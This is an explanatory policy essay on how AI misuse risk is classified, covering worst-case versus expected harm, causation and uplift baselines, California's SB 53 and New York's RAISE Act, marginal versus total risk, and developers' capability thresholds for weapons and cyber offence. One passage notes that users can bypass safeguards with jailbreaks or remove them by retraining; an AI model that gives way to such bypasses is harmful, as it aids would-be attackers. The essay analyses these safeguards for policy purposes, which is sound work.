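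The third premise describes what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can't put probabilities on the outcomes. Clarke argues in *Possibilistic thinking* that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution of events from which to calculate probabilities. There is even less evidence about mass killings with AI help. Still, assessors are rarely completely ignorant. They may not know whether an attempt has a 0.01% or a 1% chance of killing 5,000 people, but still be confident that it is much more likely to kill nobody.

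The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, a version of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein defended precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He is more cautious in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application. There he warns of serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own.

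Withholding an AI model could also do harm, for example by delaying a vaccine or driving users to a competitor with weaker safeguards. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security expert Schneier argues that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant a country could run short of electricity and collapse. He also objects that such thinking covers the risks of a decision but not its benefits. Caputo and colleagues agree that assessors should consider the benefits lost when a developer withholds a system, but think nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them with the risks.

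Part of Sunstein's earlier case doesn't depend on maximin. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. In the example, the 5,000-death outcome accounts for 5 of the 5.63 expected deaths, or 89%, so anyone who calculates the average correctly already gives that outcome most of the weight.

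### When everything is in the top class

A problem with classifying technologies by their worst conceivable outcome is that people can misuse almost anything. In 2016, a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd. If the top class started at 50 deaths, it would include lorries as well as chatbots.

A plausibility filter solves only part of the problem, because it excludes implausible attacks but not harmless tools. Once a poisoning with 5,000 deaths counts as plausible, every tool that could contribute to it returns to the top class. The UK register avoids this problem because it ranks emergencies, not the products people might use to cause them. A scheme for AI systems also has to consider how much the system would add to what an attacker could do without it.

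### Imagination and evidence

Schneier's main objection is that worst-case thinking "substitutes imagination for thinking". People imagine the worst outcome, then act as if it were certain. In his view this rewards ignorance, because people can imagine more when they know less.

*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the "1% doctrine", attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, as one of the clearest illustrations of worst-case thinking. The doctrine holds that the government should respond to a 1% chance of some terrorist threats as if they were certain. The attempt in the example has exactly a 1% chance of killing at least 60 people. A planner who followed the doctrine would prepare for at least 60 deaths per attempt, although the average is 5.63.

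Clarke disagrees with Schneier less than one might expect, because he wants thinking about possibilities to balance thinking about probabilities, not replace it. Airline passengers know that crashes are very rare, but also what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet, and Clarke thinks it is reasonable to take both into account. He also argues that worst cases need not be imaginary. In his account, experts had predicted a disaster like Katrina, including how many residents would not leave, and engineers could have kept the water out.

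The UK's internal guide requires appropriate evidence for each scenario, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, to limit speculation. But a scenario can be based on good evidence and still be much too mild. Before 2020, British planners had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and another for a new infectious disease, with 200. They based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Covid-19, which is caused by a related virus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times as many as in that scenario.

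The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* calls British planners' exclusive reliance on SARS a significant error and concludes that another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) describes panic and utter neglect as opposite mistakes. Schneier's examples are mostly of panic, while the SARS scenario was closer to neglect. An AI developer could make the same error as the British planners if it considered only past attacks involving chatbots, all of which were small.

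The inquiry recommends assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst cases, according to its *About this module* page. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible government secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to do this for pandemics. The UK government already does it for some attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2025* lists three sizes of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and rates the overall impact of the largest as catastrophic, the middle one as moderate and the smallest as limited. An AI developer could do the same with the example by assessing one, 60 and 5,000 deaths separately. That would take more work than choosing one figure, but the developer would no longer have to decide which of them is the worst case.

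### When rare extremes dominate

A class based on the worst conceivable outcome depends entirely on the rarest outcome in the list. If an assessor decides that 5,000 deaths are impossible, the worst case drops to 60 deaths, even though the outcomes of 99.9% of attempts are unchanged.

Averages are less sensitive to the list but very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of 5,000 deaths is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average falls from 5.63 to 1.13. If it is 1%, the average rises to 50.63, just above California's number. Nobody can estimate the chance of a very rare attack to within a factor of ten with much confidence, so using expected harm doesn't solve the problem.

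Rare extremes deserve most of the attention if they account for most of the expected deaths. In a 2021 paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, similarly recommended an emphasis on the total risk from "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" (quoted in Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*). An assessor who routinely discards highly unlikely outcomes would miss those effects.

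Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm but would express each tier's limits as an X% chance of Y harm. A developer can then set a separate limit for each level of severity, so extreme outcomes count without determining the whole classification. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

Suppose a developer allows at most a 2% chance per attempt of more than 50 deaths, and at most a 0.2% chance of more than 1,000. The example system is within both limits, at 1% and 0.1%. But Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers that match the likely measurement error, with larger buffers in higher tiers. If its estimates could be three times too low, the developer should use 3% and 0.3% instead. Both exceed the limits, so the system moves up a tier.

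The method still needs estimates. Caputo and colleagues think it suits cybersecurity best, because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones and organisations already report many incidents. For risks with unacceptably wide error bars, they would use a set of representative scenarios, and if scenarios don't work either, they would test what the system can do. Mass killing with a biological weapon is one of the most severe kinds of misuse and one of the hardest to quantify. For such attacks, several scenarios with rough likelihoods are probably less misleading than a single average and more useful than a single worst case.

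### Before or after safeguards

A worst case also depends on which protections the assessor assumes. Britain's influenza scenario, with 820,000 deaths, assumed almost no countermeasures, while the 2019 scenario for a new infectious disease, with 200 deaths, assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects different policies as well as different diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the risk assessments did not always state such assumptions.

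AI assessments can have the same problem. Suppose a safeguard stops nine in ten of the attempts in the example, regardless of how many people each would have killed.

| Measure | Deaths without the safeguard | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst conceivable | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 99.9th percentile | 60 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 5.63 | 0.563 |

If a system is classified by its worst conceivable outcome, its developer gets no credit for a safeguard and so has less reason to build one. Classifying by average harm would give full credit, which may be too much, because safeguards are likely to stop careless and unskilled attackers first, and people capable of killing 5,000 are probably careful and skilled. If a safeguard stopped every attempt that would have killed one person or 60, but none that would have killed 5,000, expected harm would fall only from 5.63 to 5.

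Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards. In early 2025, they judged virtually all safeguards inadequate or unreliable because users could bypass them with jailbreaks or remove them by retraining the model. Caputo and colleagues would let safeguards move a system into a lower tier after a fresh evaluation. But they accept that an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier regardless of its safeguards if attackers can remove or circumvent them.

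Developers need to estimate the worst case without safeguards to know how strong the safeguards have to be. When deciding whether to release the model, they should use the worst case with safeguards, provided the safeguards hold up against the most capable attackers. But if they plan to publish the model's weights, they should base the decision on the worst case without safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

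## How much the AI must contribute to the deaths

Once assessors have settled on a death toll, they have to decide how much of it to attribute to the AI. In a poisoning, for example, a person has to read the chatbot's answers, get the materials, prepare the poison and carry out the attack, and might have managed all of that without the chatbot. But a scheme that counted only deaths an AI caused entirely by itself would never put a chatbot in a high class.

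### The candidate tests

Suppose a man with little scientific training kills 60 people with poison after months of asking a chatbot for advice. Under *but-for causation*, the chatbot is a cause if the victims would have lived had he not used it. This test fails when another cause would have been enough to produce the same result. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither is a but-for cause. Likewise, the poisoner might have switched to another chatbot and killed the same people, in which case the first chatbot would not be a but-for cause.

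Courts have loosened the test for such cases. California's standard jury instructions define a *substantial factor* as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. *Material contribution* is a similar test. In a British case from 1956, a foundry worker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He won because dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to his illness, although nobody could show he would have stayed healthy without it.

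Testers can measure *uplift* before anyone dies because it describes groups of people, not a single past event. They compare how often people succeed at a task using the AI with how often they succeed using a stated set of other tools. Testers can report the result as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can make it seem much larger or smaller. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold, but it is less than one percentage point.

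In *On Defining “Killer AI”*, a Mercatus Center policy brief, Summers and Coronado (2023) proposed counting the human steps between an AI's output and the harm. Each step, which they call a "reaction", must need a separate decision and can't be merged with another. For example, using an AI's output to make a chemical weapon and then releasing it counts as two steps. They would consider the AI directly responsible if the number of steps is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm.

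The number of steps measures how far the AI was from the deaths, but not how much it helped. A chemistry textbook is also two steps away. Making the weapon might take a year and releasing it a minute, but each counts as one step. The brief also gives no thresholds, leaving them to a group of developers, academics and legislators, who would decide case by case.

### California's wording

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the casualties. Releasing the model can therefore be enough to count as the developer's contribution. Goodwin, a law firm, paraphrases the test as whether using the model "could cause" the deaths. Contributing is easier to satisfy than causing, because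 a developer can contribute to deaths that someone else, such as a poisoner, causes. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the vetoed bill that preceded the law, covered both with the phrase "cause or materially enable".

The law doesn't define "materially contribute", but two exclusions narrow it. The more important one excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). Legislators added it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Other foundation models don't count as sources, so a developer can't argue that an answer is harmless just because other chatbots would give it. The wording leaves unclear whether the exclusion applies when somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website,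 which is arguably a separate source.

This exclusion covers only information. It doesn't apply when an AI agent orders supplies or works out from a photograph why an experiment failed, even if the underlying chemistry is in a library.

The other exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems redundant, since a catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

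### New York's intervening human

New York first tried to deal with the poisoner explicitly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. If a human inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only under these conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
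- the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The foreseeability condition could have excluded most malicious misuse. If one user in a hundred million commits a mass poisoning, a developer can foresee that this might happen but could argue that it isn't a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The prevention condition is more useful because it links responsibility to safeguards the developer could have built.

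The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the current text, replaces the earlier wording with California's causation wording and both of its exclusions. It has no clause on intervening humans, but it still implies a human actor, since a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon must be assisting someone. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm.

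That argument matters less under the amended act. The original act banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act penalises developers that fail to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, or that make false statements about them. Causation now matters mainly for deciding which risks a framework must cover and which incidents a developer must report. A law that makes developers pay victims needs a stricter causal link. For example, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers liable for certain injuries regardless of how careful they were, but only if a model "factually and proximately caused" the injuries. *Proximate* cause legally requires, in addition, that the cause be closely enough connected to the harm.

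### Why the baseline decides the answer

Any measure of uplift needs a *baseline*, the tools people would have without the model. Suppose 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model. The table compares that rate with three invented baselines. Its last column gives the share of successful novices who would have failed with the baseline tools.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift in percentage points | Ratio | Successes that depend on the model |
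|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 18 | 10 | 90% |
| Today's internet, without AI models | 5% | 15 | 4 | 75% |
| Other AI models available today | 19% | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |

The last column links uplift to but-for causation. Out of 100 novices with the model, 20 succeed. Assuming the model never causes someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, if 2 of those 20 would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, the other 18, or 90%, owe their success to the model. So the model is probably a but-for cause of any given success when measured against the first two baselines, but probably not against the last, even though the model is the same in each case.

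Companies have chosen different baselines. For the class that triggers strong safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's framework took account of downloadable models that were already available. Meta's was stricter and reserved its "critical" class for cases where the attack would not happen without "this particular model". Few models could meet that test, because a model fails it if any rival model could have enabled the same attack.

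Readers often can't tell which baseline a company used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify it. The term "pre-AI" is also imprecise. The paper gives 2023-level technology as an example, but GPT-4 came out in March of that year.

A fixed baseline, however, becomes less useful over time. Testers can't easily give people the internet of 2021 now that search engines answer questions with AI. As models improve, more of them will also show a large uplift over the 2021 baseline, until the class no longer separates the most dangerous models from the rest. In the example, the rival models, with an uplift of 17 points, would be in the same class as the new one. That seems right if they are almost as useful to a poisoner, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the models.

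### How the comparison can ratchet

When developers compare their models with each other's, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose novices start with a 2% success rate, and five developers each release two models a year. Each model raises the success rate by 2 percentage points over the best one available, and all the developers treat an uplift of 5 points as serious. No release counts as serious when compared with rivals' models, yet the success rate reaches 22% after a year. The third release would have counted as serious if developers had compared it with the original 2%, because it raised the rate to 8%.

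*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can also stay under the limit by releasing smaller improvements more often. It adds that having more developers multiplies the effect, so ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add 10%.

Safeguards can weaken step by step in the same way. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum. If the other developer blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to 51%, as long as it judged that this wouldn't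 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make that judgement well. A company may overestimate a rival's model because of its publicity, or not know about safeguards that the rival keeps secret. They also warn that a single careless developer could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once.

### Hard cases

SB 53 excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", so the exclusion applies if a chatbot repeats a passage from a library book. If the chatbot combines thirty scattered articles, corrects their mistakes and answers follow-up questions, the finished plan isn't public in such a form, even if every fact in it is. A book in a language the user can't read is harder to classify, because it is public but useless to him until the chatbot translates it. OpenAI considers more directly whether the user could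 have found the information without the chatbot. Its examples for the class that requires strong safeguards include accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to obtain from the open internet or manuals.

**Help that saves time but adds no ability.** Suppose a chemist could prepare an attack alone in twelve months, and a chatbot cuts this to three. People who plan attacks may lose heart, run out of money or get caught. If there is a 10% chance of this each month, he has a 28% chance of finishing alone and a 73% chance with the chatbot, which makes him more than two and a half times as likely to finish. An assessor who considers only whether he could have done it alone, as a strict but-for test seems to require, would miss this increase. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track avoid this mistake, because an outcome can count as new if existing tools could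 not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or by the same people.

If a chatbot tells an angry man that his plan to kill is justified, and he carries it out with a weapon he already owns, the chatbot has encouraged him without giving him information or increasing his ability to kill. It may still be a but-for cause of the deaths, although no one can test whether he would have acted without it. SB 53 would not cover the case because encouragement isn't expert-level assistance.

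Counting the steps between an AI's output and a death works better for cases that a scheme measuring only what people can do with an AI will miss. Summers and Coronado discuss two such cases. The first is Molly Russell, a British girl who died by suicide in 2017 after social media algorithms had shown her a great deal of self-harm material. They count only one step between the algorithms' output and her death, because her distress was not a decision. They are less sure about the second case, a man who becomes radicalised online and then plans an attack, since more depends on his own choices.

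The but-for test is a poor guide when several AI systems each make a small contribution. Suppose a poisoner splits his project between five chatbots so that none of them is given the whole plan. All five are but-for causes if each supplies a part he could not get elsewhere, but none is if any of them could have replaced any other, even though the chatbots did the same work in both cases. Material contribution gives a more sensible answer, since a fifth of the work is hardly negligible, but that answer would become doubtful if he used fifty chatbots. SB 53's exclusion for harm "in combination with other software" doesn't resolve the problem, because it also depends on whether each model's contribution was material.

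If the poisoner has to copy one chatbot's answer into the next, each copy may count as another human step. Counting steps would then make the first chatbot look less responsible the more chatbots he uses. The better remedy is to test the models together and compare the results with a baseline without any of them.

### Marginal risk or total risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and *total* or absolute risk includes the baseline. The case for using marginal risk is that it describes what a decision would change. If withholding a model would save nobody, because anyone planning a poisoning would use another model, it would only deprive everyone else of the model's benefits. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to quantify total risk well.

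Anthropic adds an argument about competition. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, but its current policy drops that commitment. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns that fixed historical standards could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

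Other industries accept comparisons with existing products. A principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. But the trains already in service passed an inspection, whereas a rival chatbot needed no approval. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot adds risk even if it is no worse than the first.

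One argument for using total risk is that marginal risk can leave deaths unattributed to any developer. Suppose ten interchangeable chatbots together lead to 30 additional killings a year. Withdrawing any one of them would prevent none, because its users would switch to another. Each developer could then truthfully report zero marginal risk, even though the chatbots together lead to 30 killings a year. *Marginal risk is BS* makes the related argument that, with only three to ten frontier developers, an equal share of the total risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total were an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it would hardly be acceptable.

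A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably object to being held responsible for all 30 deaths, because no developer controls the total. The company could only leave the market, and the deaths would continue. This objection does not apply to a government, which can set rules for all ten chatbots at once and so prevent deaths that no single developer could.

A company can also use the two measures for different purposes. Under OpenAI's framework, a rival's carelessness may change the safeguards a model needs, but the model is still classified by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so its classification still reflects the danger. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other developers' models already do. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive,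 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must all approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for a company to call a dangerous model safe by comparing it with rivals' models, though they don't make the comparison more accurate.

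## Capability thresholds as a substitute for counting deaths

A developer can measure uplift before anyone dies. To estimate deaths from the result, it would also have to know how many people want to kill, how many of them would use its model and how far each would get in an attack. Frontier developers mostly skip that calculation and instead describe abilities that would make mass killing much easier. They move a model into a higher risk class once it has one of these abilities.

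### From an ability to a possible killing

The reasoning behind a capability threshold runs roughly like this:

1. The model can give a certain kind of person a certain kind of dangerous help.
2. At least one such person wants to kill many people.
3. That person can get access to the model and to whatever else the attack requires.
4. The model could therefore contribute to a mass killing.

Developers test the first premise and largely assume the second, which is fairly safe for a popular product. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in ten million of them wants to commit mass murder, that makes 50 people. Safeguards address the third premise by trying to deny such people access, for example by blocking dangerous requests or vetting users. They don't remove the ability itself, so they don't lower a capability class, just as they didn't move the runaway car out of the deadliest column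 of the military grid.

Meeting a capability threshold shows only that a mass killing is possible. If one in a hundred million of a model's 500 million users wanted to commit one, rather than one in ten million, there would be five such people instead of 50. Expected deaths would be about a tenth as high, but the model would stay in the same class.

"Whatever else the attack requires" also covers a great deal. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, and its attempts with biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. Motive, money and education may therefore not be enough to kill on that scale, but a model that supplied the missing skill could make the most difference to groups like this one.

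Under these schemes, deaths still matter when developers choose which abilities to test for. OpenAI tracks an ability only if testers can measure it and it has a plausible path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and existing tools must be unable to produce it. Because OpenAI considers the possible death toll at this stage, it doesn't have to estimate it again for each model.

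OpenAI tracks only abilities that can be measured, so it might not track one that could be used to kill thousands if nobody knew how to test for it. The company keeps a separate list of abilities that need more research or don't meet its criteria for other reasons, including help with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

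### The thresholds at three developers

Developers revise their thresholds often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is still at version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, but no successor seems to have appeared by early December. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the levels High and Critical. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. The table lists Google DeepMind's thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels", as they stood in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

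| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating known threats | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production process without people | Millions of deaths |
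| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone who can set a goal, or nobody | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or running new kinds of attack from a general instruction | "Catastrophe", for example through military or industrial systems |
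| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit | An event at least comparable to Covid-19 |
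| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Uplift in high-impact attacks | The same |

Anthropic has no cyber row because its policy contains no cyber threshold.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both start with helping novices with known weapons, then move to helping skilled people with new ones. There are far more novices than experts, so helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Helping experts adds fewer attackers, but each of them might do much more damage. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. An earlier version of its policy had a threshold for helping moderately resourced state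 programmes, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

A model that helped trained experts make a known weapon faster would meet neither of OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds, because High covers help to novices and Critical covers new threats or models that work alone. Anthropic's two thresholds also leave out this case. The omission is reasonable if such experts could manage without the model, but less reasonable if the model greatly improved their chances of finishing before they gave up or got caught.

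Small differences in wording can also change how a model is classified. OpenAI's High level covers help with creating a weapon, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it. A model that could guide a novice through production but not deployment might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI also concentrates on biological tests, because biological weapons could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons. If a model were much better at chemistry than at biology, OpenAI could therefore classify it at too low a level.

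Anthropic's policy generally reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company addresses statutory definitions, like the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. The chemical attack with 60 deaths would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would be unlikely to destabilise global systems. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons of this kind might still stop it.

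Google DeepMind's thresholds differ from the others because they include expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Strictly speaking, testing the model's abilities isn't enough to show that it has reached such a threshold. Assessors must also make assumptions about attackers, which the reference scenarios presumably supply.

### What happens when a model meets a threshold

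OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified what those safeguards must achieve. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that meet either of its weapons thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these protections include filters on dangerous content, access controls and security measures, and the commitment applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't promise to follow them alone.

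A model rated "Critical" can still be released, although the name suggests a ban. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November with that rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities.

### Risk tiers under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits the companies that sign it to this method. The final version, from July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the company defines *systemic risk tiers* in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The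 company then explains how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The code lets the company define its own tiers. OpenAI published its tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, with three for cyber offence and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, but for cyber offence OpenAI adds that a Tier 2 model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", which the older text does not mention.

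Tier 1, the lowest tier, is new. For weapons, it includes models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. OpenAI's examples include finding relevant scientific literature and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. Even such detailed guidance can stay in Tier 1 as long as it doesn't enable a novice to create a known threat.

OpenAI may already need a Tier 4 to meet the code's requirement for an unreached tier. Its highest cyber tier has nearly the same wording as its Critical threshold, and the company has rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as Critical. Unless OpenAI has added a tier since May or interprets the two texts differently, these models have reached the top of the scale. A scale without an unreached tier can't distinguish today's most capable models from far more capable ones.

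### Yellow and red lines in China

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with two kinds of threshold. A *yellow line* is an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. A *red line* marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it calls for suspending development or deployment.

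The reasoning is more explicit in the Chinese framework than in the American ones. Assessors consider where people will use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that would enable the harm. These correspond roughly to access, a willing actor and capability. In principle, a strong model could therefore get a lower rating in a closed laboratory than on a public website. OpenAI would give the model the same capability level in both places and vary the safeguards.

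In a technical report accompanying the framework, the laboratory found that none of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of these models had crossed the yellow line.

### Two hacking models in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced the same month, to meet. Yet Mythos Preview did better when both models were tested on the same cyber range, a simulated network used to measure hacking ability. It completed the entire attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

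With only ten attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six if the two models were equally good. But even in that case, one company rated its model High while the other gave a similarly capable model no rating. Someone comparing only the labels would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous hacker.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy was in force for most of that month, and the current version still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with others through its usage policy and other work. It says it can't yet give much advance detail about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry require analysis and a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of fixed safety levels. Anthropic has also committed to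 publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Even without a threshold, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking abilities and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. That restriction was more relevant to the risk of an attack on a hospital, for example, than a label would have been.

The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic restricted the model by choice, and no cyber threshold would have stopped it from deciding otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. A threshold written in advance at least lets outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised, so OpenAI's approach seems better for cyber risks, provided outsiders can tell what its threshold means.

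### What counts as significant help

Capability thresholds are often difficult to apply. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that a literal reading of "significant help" would already cover many models. This is plausible, because chatbots have for years explained textbook chapters, translated papers and found errors in calculations, all of which significantly help a student in the ordinary sense.

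A company in this position can apply the threshold literally, but then nearly every capable model is in the high class, and the class no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. Or it can apply a narrower reading, which outsiders can't find in the text and which the company can change without announcing a new version of its policy.

None of the thresholds in the table defines "significant" with a quantity, such as a rise of ten percentage points or a doubling of the success rate. Statistical significance can't replace one, because it depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. Suppose 5% of novices complete a dangerous task without a model and 8% complete it with one. That difference would be statistically significant in a trial with 1,000 people in each group but not in one with 50, although the model would be just as dangerous in both cases.

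Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, in a May 2026 update meant "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history. The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A team using the model must be able to do everything, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a few hundred, for example).

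This is clearer because it gives assessors something definite to compare the model with. It is also narrower, because a model that triples the speed of such a specialist already on a team hasn't substituted for anyone. The comparison is also hard to make, because assessors would need access to some of the few hundred specialists and nobody can safely test the whole process. The threshold for known weapons still uses the phrase "significantly help", but the dispute over its meaning matters less as long as Anthropic applies the required protections anyway.

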